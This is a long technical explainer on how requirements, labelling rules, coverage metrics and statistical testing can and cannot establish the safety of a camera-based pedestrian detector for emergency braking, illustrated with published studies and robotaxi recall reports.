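*CAMUS* (2019) uses simulators instead. A simulator places the pedestrian in the scene, so the correct output is known for every image it can generate. For these images, engineers have something close to a complete specification and could in principle prove that the detector meets it. The proof would not cover images from a real camera, which contain people, clothes and weather that nobody has programmed into the simulator.

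### Human eyesight as the yardstick

Salay and Czarnecki list snow, lighting, season and clutter among the changes that should not affect whether an image is classified as showing a pedestrian. No detector can meet this requirement unless the amount of change is limited, since enough snow hides anyone. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment. If a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the model's output either.

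They started with 50 transformations from existing image software and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select those that could lead to harm. They tested eight, including frost, defocus blur, random noise and changes in contrast. To compare such different effects, they defined a measure of visual change, Δv. It builds on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an established estimate of how much of an image's visible content survives a change:

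Δv = 1 − VIF

If the change is invisible or improves the image, Δv is 0. A heavily frosted image with a VIF of 0.16 has a Δv of 0.84.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, accuracy held until Δv reached 0.84, and people gave the same answer as for the original until it reached 0.91.

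Each threshold yields a requirement that a program can check. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on frosted images with a Δv of at most 0.84 as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation, which can be checked without labels, requires the model to keep its answer on frosted images with a Δv of at most 0.91 as often as it does on images that have barely changed.

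None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but the shortfalls were often small. ResNet50, a widely used model, correctly classified 99.5 percent of the original images and 99.1 percent of those with added noise. The test also included a margin for sampling error. Given the spread that Hu and colleagues report, ResNet50 would have had to score one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, which is impossible from 99.5 percent. The size of each model's shortfall is therefore more informative than whether it passed. On a set of small, low-resolution images, one model lost more than five percentage points of accuracy under frost.

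Both requirements compare a model with itself. Hu and colleagues describe a model that satisfies correctness-preservation because it classifies one third of the images correctly both before and after they are brightened. A detector that performed equally badly in sunshine and frost would also pass. Both requirements therefore have to be combined with a requirement on absolute performance.

Whether human tolerance is the right standard depends on the system's purpose. It is a natural minimum for a machine that takes over a task people do by sight, and testers can use it to choose which variations are worth testing. But automatic emergency braking is meant for moments when the driver has failed to react, and most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, where people see poorly. A detector that failed wherever human vision fails would help least in the conditions where most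 of these deaths happen. The manufacturer may have good reason to require better-than-human performance at night, and a better camera or another sensor may make that possible.

The experiment's participants also saw each still picture for only a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a figure for longer and see it move. They looked for cars, not pedestrians, and Hu and colleagues expect the thresholds to apply only to images of the same kind. For frost, the accuracy threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution images. This matters for the example car because a distant pedestrian occupies a tiny part of the frame, and frost that leaves a large car recognisable could hide her completely. The manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes.

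Even then, the altered images would lack much of what happens in bad weather. Software can add frost to a photograph taken in July, but it does not give the people in it hats and thick coats or make them hurry with their heads down. Digital darkening does not reproduce the glare of oncoming headlights on a wet road. Hu and colleagues applied one transformation at a time, so their requirements do not cover rain, darkness and a dirty lens together. They also excluded hazards that develop over time.

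### Requirements for images and labels

Data requirements state what the training and test images must contain, with extra weight on riskier conditions. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) wrote such requirements for an emergency braking system in dense city traffic, with details taken from SMIRK's safety case. Of the road users in the images, at least 10 percent must be wheelchair users, 15 percent e-scooter users and 5 percent children, and 5 percent must be more than half hidden. These shares are deliberately higher than on most streets, so a detector's overall miss rate on such images does not predict its miss rate on the road.

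Images also need labels, which annotators supply by following written rules. Peng and colleagues write each rule in a fixed form that gives the trigger, the setting, the required action and the reason. If a pedestrian is partly hidden, the annotator draws the box around the estimated full body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point where they touch the ground. If a figure appears in a shop window with no matching person in the street, the annotator ignores it, because reflections can cause false braking. The customer rejects a batch if the annotators have missed 1 percent or more of the road users. The labels have to be more accurate than the detector, because nobody can measure a small error rate against labels that contain more errors.

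Many data sets distinguish pedestrians from riders, but labelling rules differ on borderline cases. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used rule that counts someone sitting on a bicycle at a traffic light as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. Peng and colleagues would label the same cyclist a rider, because they define a rider as any person on a bicycle, e-scooter or similar vehicle. They also class wheelchair users as riders, with an extra label, whereas Salay and Czarnecki treat them as pedestrians. A limit on the share of pedestrians the detector may miss therefore has no fixed meaning without the labelling guide, since it includes wheelchair users under one set of rules and omits them under another. For braking, the safest remedy is to apply the limit to all road users together.

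Adding rules does not remove every doubt. In many images the cyclist's feet are out of sight, and a rule for that case will have exceptions too. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules could cover every imaginable case, and that annotators cannot remember a very long guide, so adding rules eventually causes errors.

They therefore measure the remaining doubt. Several annotators answer whether an object is a human being with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If p is the share of "yes" among the definite answers and γ is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer, the ambiguity is

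α = 1 − γ × |2p − 1|

If six of ten annotators answer "yes", two "no" and two "can't tell", then p = 0.75, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.6. Unanimous answers give α = 0, and an even split gives α = 1.

Schwirten and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector with and without the objects whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more. They used another model to estimate annotators' answers instead of collecting new ones. Removing the ambiguous objects improved precision and lowered recall slightly, and the overall result was better except for heavily hidden pedestrians. They recommend such pruning especially for safety-critical applications, provided that the data remain representative. That condition is hard to meet for the example car, because a child emerging from behind a parked van is mostly hidden and so difficult to label, but is also among the people the car most urgently needs to detect. Keeping these examples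 and accepting more false detections may be safer. Peng and colleagues' rule that annotators set aside images too blurred to classify raises a similar problem, because the car cannot do the same with blurred frames while driving.

Labelling rules in industry are often less careful than this. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about how they write labelling requirements. The interviewees described rules that were vague, changed mid-project or differed between teams, and some were unsure whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. Teams often discovered a gap only when annotators ran into it, and then had to send finished batches back. Tight budgets also caused errors, and one interviewee estimated that correcting them cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first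 place.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) uses the same series of interviews to identify 18 recurring types of labelling error, from badly drawn boxes to annotators not knowing what the labels are for. Peng and colleagues later traced these errors to 44 root causes. They judged that agreements made before labelling starts could address 29 of these causes, and that detailed rules for individual cases could address 18. If they are right, many labelling errors arise because customers and annotators have never agreed on the task. But they were assessing their own method, which they had not yet tried in a company.

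Requirements can also become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, 13 of them from industry, about what happens as models, sensors and regulations change. Developers retrain a model or replace a camera without updating the requirements, which eventually no longer match the system. Checks that should follow each change pile up, and the safety evidence lags behind the software. For the example car, a camera with a different lens would change the number of pixels a pedestrian occupies at 40 m, undermining every test result from the old camera.

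The interviews show what goes wrong, but not how often it does or how many detection errors result. All four studies of labelling and requirements since 2025 come from overlapping groups of researchers in Gothenburg, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent studies would be.

### Where conforming detectors can still disagree

Czarnecki and Salay offer a way to see how much these requirements cover by treating perception as a form of measurement. Engineers who measure a length list everything that could distort the reading and estimate the remaining uncertainty, rather than claim to know the true value. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven sources of uncertainty for a learned perception component. The examples and remedies below apply their list to the car.

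| Source of uncertainty | Example | Requirement that can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | People disagree on whether a waiting cyclist is a pedestrian | Class definitions in the labelling guide |
| Situations covered in development | The training images show no wheelchair users at night | Quotas for the data |
| The situation itself | A van hides most of a child | A stated minimum of visibility, which excludes the case without solving it |
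| The sensor | A person at 40 m covers too few pixels | Resolution derived from the stopping distance |
| Labelling | An annotator overlooks someone | Acceptance limits and audits |
| The model | The detector has learned to rely on visible legs | Invariants and human thresholds, for the changes they name |
| Differences in operation | A minor collision has knocked the camera out of line | Only the stated operating domain |

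The paper is a proposal, and it does not measure how much each source contributes or show how to combine the sources into one figure. Still, the list shows that requirements are weakest for what the model has learned and what it will meet on the road, where engineers can set limits only for changes they have thought of. They can write fairly direct rules for concepts, data, sensors and labels.

Suppose two detectors meet the deadline at 19 m within the tolerable miss rate, obey the invariants, and handle frost as well as people do. Both were trained on data that satisfied every quota and audit. A man then crosses the road carrying a mattress that covers him from head to knee, and only one detector reports a pedestrian. Anyone watching would know that it was right, but the other detector may still conform to every requirement, because the tolerable miss rate allows some misses and no other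 rule covers this case.

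## The range of images the component may meet

The requirements for the example car do not mention a man behind a mattress, or countless other sights. To judge how well a set of test images represents what the camera will see, engineers need some idea of the range of possible inputs. The size of that range depends on whether they count arrays of pixel values, images that a camera could record, or driving conditions described in words.

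### Pixel arrays and camera images

A 1920 × 1080 colour frame has 6,220,800 values, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256 to the power 6,220,800 possible frames, or about 10 to the power 15 million. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would record only about 4 × 10¹³ frames in a year.

Almost all of these arrays look like the static on an untuned television. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values because they show the same coat or the same stretch of road, whereas those in a random array are unrelated. The images that a camera could record are therefore a vanishingly small fraction of all possible arrays.

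The possible images are still far too many to list. Suppose the camera points at an empty street and electronic noise can leave each pixel value unchanged or shift it up or down by one. That single view can produce 3 to the power 6,220,800 frames, or about 10 to the power 3 million, and a person could not tell them apart. Engineers can state as an invariant that the detector should treat all these frames alike. But differences in where people stand, what they wear and how the light falls on them multiply the number again, and these differences can matter.

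The component's input space consists of all the inputs it could receive, including ones unlike ordinary street scenes. A loose cable can turn half the rows of an image black, and people can create misleading scenes on purpose. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stop sign that a detector misses because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the model.

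An engineer who tried to guarantee the detector's behaviour for every possible pixel array would work almost entirely on random noise. Limiting the guarantee to images a camera could record would require defining that set in terms of pixels, which nobody can do, just as nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

### Describing the operating domain in words

Manufacturers instead describe the operating domain. Under the car industry's usual definition, from the standards body SAE, the description can include limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and any features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. An illustrative description for the example car might use 15 attributes with four values each:

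| Part of the description | Attributes and values |
|---|---|
| Road | Street: residential, shopping, main road, industrial. Layout: straight, bend, crest, junction. Surface: dry, wet, icy, snow-covered |
| Weather | Precipitation: none, drizzle, heavy rain, snow. Air: clear, haze, mist, dense fog. Lens: clean, wet, muddy, iced |
| Light | Level: daylight, dusk, lit night, unlit night. Glare: none, low sun, headlights, shop lights |
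| Objects | Person: child, adult, older adult, wheelchair user. Clothing: pale, dark, patterned, reflective. Share hidden: none, under a third, one to two thirds, more. Background: wall, parked cars, shop window, greenery |
| Behaviour | Posture: upright, bending, sitting, lying. Speed: still, walking, jogging, running. Direction: from the left, from the right, towards the car, away from it |

Even with one value chosen for each attribute, many different images are possible. If the values describe a child in dark clothes walking out from between parked cars on a dry residential street in daylight, the cars can still be any colour, the child can be looking either way, and a tree may cast a shadow across her face. Engineers can add an attribute for the colour of the cars, but "blue" still covers an enormous number of pixel patterns.

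Abrecht and colleagues call this the "highly limited specifiability" of the operating domain. They argue that the possible combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels, and that nobody can identify every property of the world that matters. The useful level of detail also depends on who needs the description. Engineers who plan the car's path through a junction need to know the lanes, signs and road users, but not their colour and texture, which matter to engineers who work on the camera. Four Bosch engineers wrote the paper, drawing on discussions with safety experts. It reports no experiment, but the argument about pixels needs none because it follows from counting.

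Even if engineers cannot specify the content of images in detail, they can use the description to decide where, when and in what weather to record. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied real conditions, because real scenes contain details that nobody thought to specify. Test tracks and simulators like SMIRK's contain far fewer of these details. But staging and simulation may be the only practical options for dangerous situations, because events such as a child running in front of a car on a snowy night are too rare to record in sufficient numbers.

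Abrecht and colleagues also distinguish the distribution of conditions in the operating domain from the distribution of pixel values from a sensor. An ageing sensor can change the pixel values while the streets, the weather and the people stay the same. A manufacturer that checked only the description of the operating domain would miss this change, even though the detector was receiving images unlike those used in its tests.

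### Counting combinations

Fifteen attributes with four values each give 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. Testers who staged one scene a second would need 34 years to stage them all. Some combinations are impossible, such as a dry road in heavy rain or a person who is lying down and running, but removing these would still leave far too many to test.

Combinatorial coverage is a less demanding goal. Testers choose a small number of attributes to consider together, usually two, and check that every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. There are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 ways to choose two attributes, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 1,680 pairs in total. A single scene has a value for every attribute and therefore covers 105 pairs at once. A few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough to cover them all. With 40 scenes, and ignoring impossible combinations,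 the limits are as follows:

| Attributes considered together | Combinations of values | Most that 40 scenes can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,680 | 1,680 (100%) |
| 3 | 29,120 | 18,200 (62.5%) |
| 4 | 349,440 | 54,600 (15.6%) |
| 15 | 1,073,741,824 | 40 |

Full pair coverage means that any two listed values have occurred together in a test. If the detector always misses people in dark clothing on unlit streets, at least one of the 40 scenes will reveal it. But each pair occurs in only 2.5 scenes on average, so if this combination causes a miss one time in ten, the tests have roughly a one in four chance of revealing the fault. Pair coverage also does not reflect how common a pair is on the road. How much engineers can infer from a test that finds no fault is a separate, statistical question.

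Other faults need more than two conditions. In May 2024, a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars and updated their software and maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

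- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Five scenes are enough to cover every combination of "yes" and "no" for each pair of these four conditions. In one scene, all four are false. In each of the others, a different one is false and the other three are true. No scene has all four true, so the car never hits the pole.

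Anyone who knew which four conditions to combine could easily have tested all 16 combinations. But the missing edge was in the map and the damage score was inside the software, so even a thorough list of roads, weather and objects would have included neither.

A coverage figure does not account for attributes missing from the list. The 15 attributes for the example car do not include what a person is carrying, so the 40 scenes could reach full pair coverage without showing anyone with a mattress, umbrella or ladder. Suppose an engineer then adds "carried object" as a sixteenth attribute, with the values nothing, bag, umbrella and large object. The number of pairs rises to 1,920. If everyone in the 40 scenes was empty-handed, the scenes cover 1,740 of those pairs, and coverage falls from 100 to 91 percent even though the detector and the tests are the same.

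### Generating rare scenarios

People overlook attributes, so researchers have begun to use language models to propose unusual situations. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) run such models on a laptop. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can improve it. A simulator then runs the scenario and measures how the system performs.

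The program uses the results to generate the next scenarios, which can be variants of one that exposed a weakness or something different. Afterwards, Hodge and colleagues group the scenarios by their measurements and descriptions to find which conditions trigger failures. They keep the records as evidence for the safety case.

They also survey other ways to generate test scenarios. Random sampling struggles with many parameters because it does not target rare cases. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter scenarios and keep the most challenging ones, have found failures that manual and random testing often missed, but they need extensive configuration. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which scenarios cause trouble, can take millions of rounds of training. Other researchers build scenarios from crash reports, which limits them to places and systems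 that have such reports.

Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did. Their scenarios are layouts of obstacles, waypoints and goals, which test navigation, whereas a pedestrian detector has to be tested on images. A language model might well suggest a man carrying a mattress as a test case, but someone would still have to photograph him or render him realistically.

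Hodge and colleagues define edge cases as rare situations on the boundaries of the operating domain. This definition is too narrow for a pedestrian detector, because rare situations also occur well inside those boundaries, such as a man carrying a mattress across a dry residential street at noon. Even if a generator produces many rare scenarios, their number doesn't indicate how many it has missed.

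### The long tail

A few conditions account for most encounters with pedestrians. A very large number of other conditions each occur very rarely, but together this long tail can make up a substantial share of encounters.

Suppose there are 100,000 different oddities, such as mattresses and bear costumes, and each occurs once in ten million encounters with pedestrians. Together they account for 1 percent of encounters. A data set of one million encounters would contain about 9,500 of these oddities. About 0.9 percent of pedestrians on the road, or one in 110, would have one of the 90,500 missing from the data. Collecting ten times as much data would reduce that share only to 0.37 percent. Real oddities vary in rarity, so the ones still missing tend to be rarer as the data set grows. Abrecht and colleagues warn particularly about heavy tails, in which the probability of extreme events falls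 too slowly for engineers to neglect them.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may respond correctly to something it has never seen, and that some mistakes are harmless. A car that confuses a new kind of stop sign with another sign that requires it to stop will still stop. Unfamiliar images are dangerous because they make errors more likely. Suppose 1 percent of a detector's encounters with pedestrians are unfamiliar. If it misses half of the pedestrians in those encounters but only one in 1,000 in the rest, the unfamiliar encounters cause about five times as many misses as all the others combined.

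Standard training does little to correct this, because it gives every example equal weight. Safety engineers commonly define risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation occurs) and severity (how much harm it does). A situation that is a thousand times rarer than another contributes as much risk if it does a thousand times as much harm. Giving riskier situations extra weight helps only if developers have thought of them and have images of them.

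The tail also changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen. Many data sets contained no scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. That may be good enough to trigger braking, but not to predict where the rider will be. At 20 km/h, a scooter covers about 8 m in the 1.5 seconds before a possible collision, while a person on foot covers about 2 m. Software that assumed a walking pace would predict that a rider 8 m from the car's lane would not reach it within those 1.5 seconds.

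A description such as "residential street, daylight" remains accurate after scooters arrive, so rereading it would not alert the manufacturer to the change. ISO 21448 therefore also requires manufacturers to watch for new risks after a system enters service. During a drive, a runtime monitor may be able to flag an unfamiliar input without a prior description of it.

### Hazards that robotaxis met in service

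Manufacturers in the United States have to notify NHTSA of safety defects, and their recall reports are a public record of situations that driverless taxis have handled badly. Unlike the example car, these taxis have several kinds of sensor and no driver. The companies write the reports themselves, usually in a few sentences, but it is often clear from them whether the software failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and responded wrongly.

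Floodwater is the clearest case of a wrong response to a detected hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. More training images of floods would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the software had already detected the water. Better recognition might still have helped if it had established that the road was impassable, though a camera cannot measure the depth of muddy water.

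As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Narrowing the domain means the cars don't have to recognise every flood, but the company has to predict where floods are likely.

Another failure to respond involved school buses, for which American drivers generally have to stop when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes moved off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users'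 behavior. The software in some cars then determined that they were in the bus's way and should move. The buses, light and weather had not changed, so an engineer who looked only for new kinds of image would not have found the cause.

Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA announced an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own investigation into incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas.

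Reuters also mentions an NHTSA investigation into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. This case is closer to the example car's task, but Reuters does not give a cause.

Construction zones involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that a motorway ramp was closed and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The report attributes this to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so a reader cannot tell how many of the seven failed to recognise it.

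Waymo's remedy, installed on all its driverless cars by 29 June, addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This precaution is useful because it works even when the car has not definitely recognized a construction zone.

The problem returned in November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on the 5th, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that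 they can return only when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states.

Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to The Machine Record, a site that collects press reports of such incidents. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the first. It had specifically updated its software for construction zones, which are easy to include in a description of the operating domain. But crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at each site, so a car that can handle the closures in one data set may not be able to handle others.

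A case involving smoke comes closer to a pure failure of recognition. On 20 June 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car then braked hard while trying to steer away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox, which had found no other event of this kind, recalled 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

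The illustrative description of the example car's domain lists haze, mist and fog but not smoke, so full pair coverage would not have required a test with smoke. Zoox had thought of smoke, however, since its update improved an existing ability to detect heavy smoke. Listing a condition is therefore only a first step, because smoke varies in colour, thickness, movement and what it hides. Fires are rare for any one car, but a fleet in a large city will meet them repeatedly. Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its cars respond in emergencies.

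According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), an earlier Zoox recall addressed a fault in which a stationary or very slow car could move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The fault required the person's posture, their position and the car's low speed to coincide, and pair coverage does not guarantee a test with all three.

The reports do not show how often robotaxis fail, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and leave out the floods, buses and closures that the cars handled correctly. Potter notes Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet could achieve that and still make mistakes at roadworks. Utility poles, school buses, floods, roadworks and smoke are familiar hazards that a developer could have listed before the first car went into service, but the particular circumstances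 in which each would cause a failure were much harder to anticipate.

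## What test results can show about images not tested

The manufacturer of the example car cannot list every situation its camera will encounter, but it can sample them, as pollsters sample voters. From test results on a good sample, it can calculate an upper limit on how often the component fails in untested encounters, without having to define a pedestrian or describe the untested images.

### Three million encounters without a miss

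Let p be the unknown probability of a miss in one encounter. A miss here means that the perception component has not reported the pedestrian by the deadline that follows from the stopping distance. The probability of getting through one encounter without a miss is 1 − p, and the probability of getting through n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke:

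(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n encounters would end without a miss. Engineers who see no miss in n encounters can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most 3/n. The last column below assumes that a test car meets 20 relevant pedestrians an hour.

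| Claimed miss rate, at most | Encounters needed without a miss | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 150,000 hours |

A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would take about six months to complete the testing in the last row. The formula does not include the number of possible images, so it does not matter that there are too many to count.

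One miss raises the requirement in the last row from 3 million encounters to about 4.7 million, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. Even a good detector can fail the test. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10 million encounters has a tenth of the claimed miss rate, but it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one miss in 3 million encounters.

The bound also applies only to the average encounter. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user at night, the 3 million include about 300 such encounters, and a clean record supports a bound of only 1 in 100 on the miss rate for that group. Supporting a bound of one in a million for the group would take 30 billion encounters of all kinds, unless the testers sought out encounters with wheelchair users at night.

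### What the calculation assumes

The formula needs independent encounters, a representative sample, correct labels and a model that stays the same. Road tests can violate all four.

Suppose the cars collect their 3 million encounters at 1,000 places and pass each place 3,000 times. If the detector's success depends entirely on the background, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials and supports a bound of 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times weaker than if every encounter were independent. Real encounters lie between these extremes, and engineers have to estimate where. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence with a second unknown, the probability that the next run fails when the last one did. Neighbouring frames depend on each other even more strongly than encounters at the same place, so counting each frame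 as a trial would inflate n further.

A sample is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as on the road. Suppose 5 percent of the test encounters take place at night but 25 percent of real ones do. The 3 million test encounters include 150,000 at night, which support a claim of at most one miss in 50,000 night encounters. If the detector does miss one in 50,000 at night, night encounters alone cause five misses per million encounters on the road, five times the claimed rate. Engineers can correct for this difference if they know both percentages, but not for a condition that is missing from the sample. If smoke hides one pedestrian in 100,000 and the detector misses all of them, that adds ten misses per million encounters.

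Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no measure of how demanding an environment is for software. Engineers can test a bridge with loads heavier than traffic will impose and infer that it will bear normal loads. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a detector, because its failures come from particular combinations of conditions, none of which need be extreme.

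Wrong labels cause a bias that is hard to detect. If an annotator overlooks a person whom the detector also missed, the test records neither an encounter nor a miss. Suppose annotators overlook one in 1,000 of the 3 million people in a test, or 3,000 people. If the detector misses 1 percent of those, 30 misses go unrecorded, or ten per million people in the test. The real share could well be higher, since people whom annotators overlook are often faint or half hidden, which makes them hard for the detector to find too.

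Logs from ordinary driving are also hard to label, because the car's own actions change what happens next. If it brakes and nobody is hurt, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts use the data recorded before an intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, so the label for whether it was necessary depends on the simulation. The paper's example is a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two false alarms and two misses.

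Many real logs would record only that there were four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The miss rate also depends on which decisions are counted. If the monitor made 50,000 decisions, only 1,000 of which called for an intervention, and it missed two of those, its miss rate was 1 in 500. Dividing by all 50,000 decisions would give a misleading 1 in 25,000.

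The last assumption fails as soon as somebody improves the detector. If a test car misses a pedestrian after 2 million encounters, the engineers will probably add similar images to the training data and retrain, which can change millions of parameters. The 2021 guide *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini give the reason in their discussion of ordinary programs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The only direct evidence that a repair worked is another long run without failures.

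### Test images that resemble the training images

A test can also mislead if its images are too similar to those in the training set, a problem known as data leakage. Suppose a developer takes the frames of a video and randomly assigns 70 percent to training and 30 percent to testing. About 9 percent of the test frames (0.3 × 0.3) will have test frames on both sides. The other 91 percent will have at least one near-copy in the training set, so the test mostly measures memorisation of the training images.

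*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about this problem with ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered it, in industry or in their academic projects. Most traced it to how they had split the data. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random in the proportions above. Another had found drives through the same location in opposite directions, which look different pixel by pixel but show the same scene. A third had leaked data on purpose in a pilot study that had too few images, and the team never released that model.

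The engineers who had encountered leakage in industry said that their teams had caught it long before production. A common warning sign was a score that seemed too good, for instance in conditions with little training data. Some teams use a pretrained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compare the lists to find near-duplicates. Others group images by GPS position and keep each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, much as SMIRK's developers did with sequences. One engineer recommended a permanent test set from places that appear nowhere in the training data.

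Engineers can report only the leaks they noticed, so it is only weakly reassuring that the teams caught these. Engineers may suspect a leak that halves the measured miss rate, but they would probably mistake a reduction of a tenth for progress. Babu and colleagues did not measure how much leakage had raised any score. Their interviews also show that some engineers know more about leakage than others. The two design engineers and two verification engineers described no leak from their own work, and one of the designers did not consider the problem because it arises later in development. The verification engineers thought mainly about whether the test covered enough scenarios, but a test can cover every scenario on the list and still consist of scenes that also appear in the training data.

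### Test images from somewhere else

For more than a decade, researchers have trained pedestrian detectors on one data set and tested them on another. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) found that detectors trained on one data set did not necessarily work well on others, although their ranking stayed fairly stable. A developer could therefore use a public benchmark to choose between methods but could not rely on the miss rate measured there to hold for other images.

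*CityPersons* (2017) introduced a large collection of labelled street scenes and used it to train two detectors, an older one called ACF and a neural network called Faster R-CNN. Training on this collection markedly lowered both detectors' average miss rate across several test sets. The paper credits the size and diversity of the collection and the quality of its bounding-box labels, but it does not separate their effects, so a developer cannot tell from it whether to spend money on more cities or on better labels.

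In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested leading pedestrian detectors on data sets they had not been trained on. Detectors that did well on their own data did poorly on the others, where a general-purpose object detector did much better. Hasan and colleagues suspect that years of competition on the same few benchmarks had tuned the specialised designs to them. This resembles leakage between training and test sets, except that the information passes through the engineers' design choices rather than through shared images.

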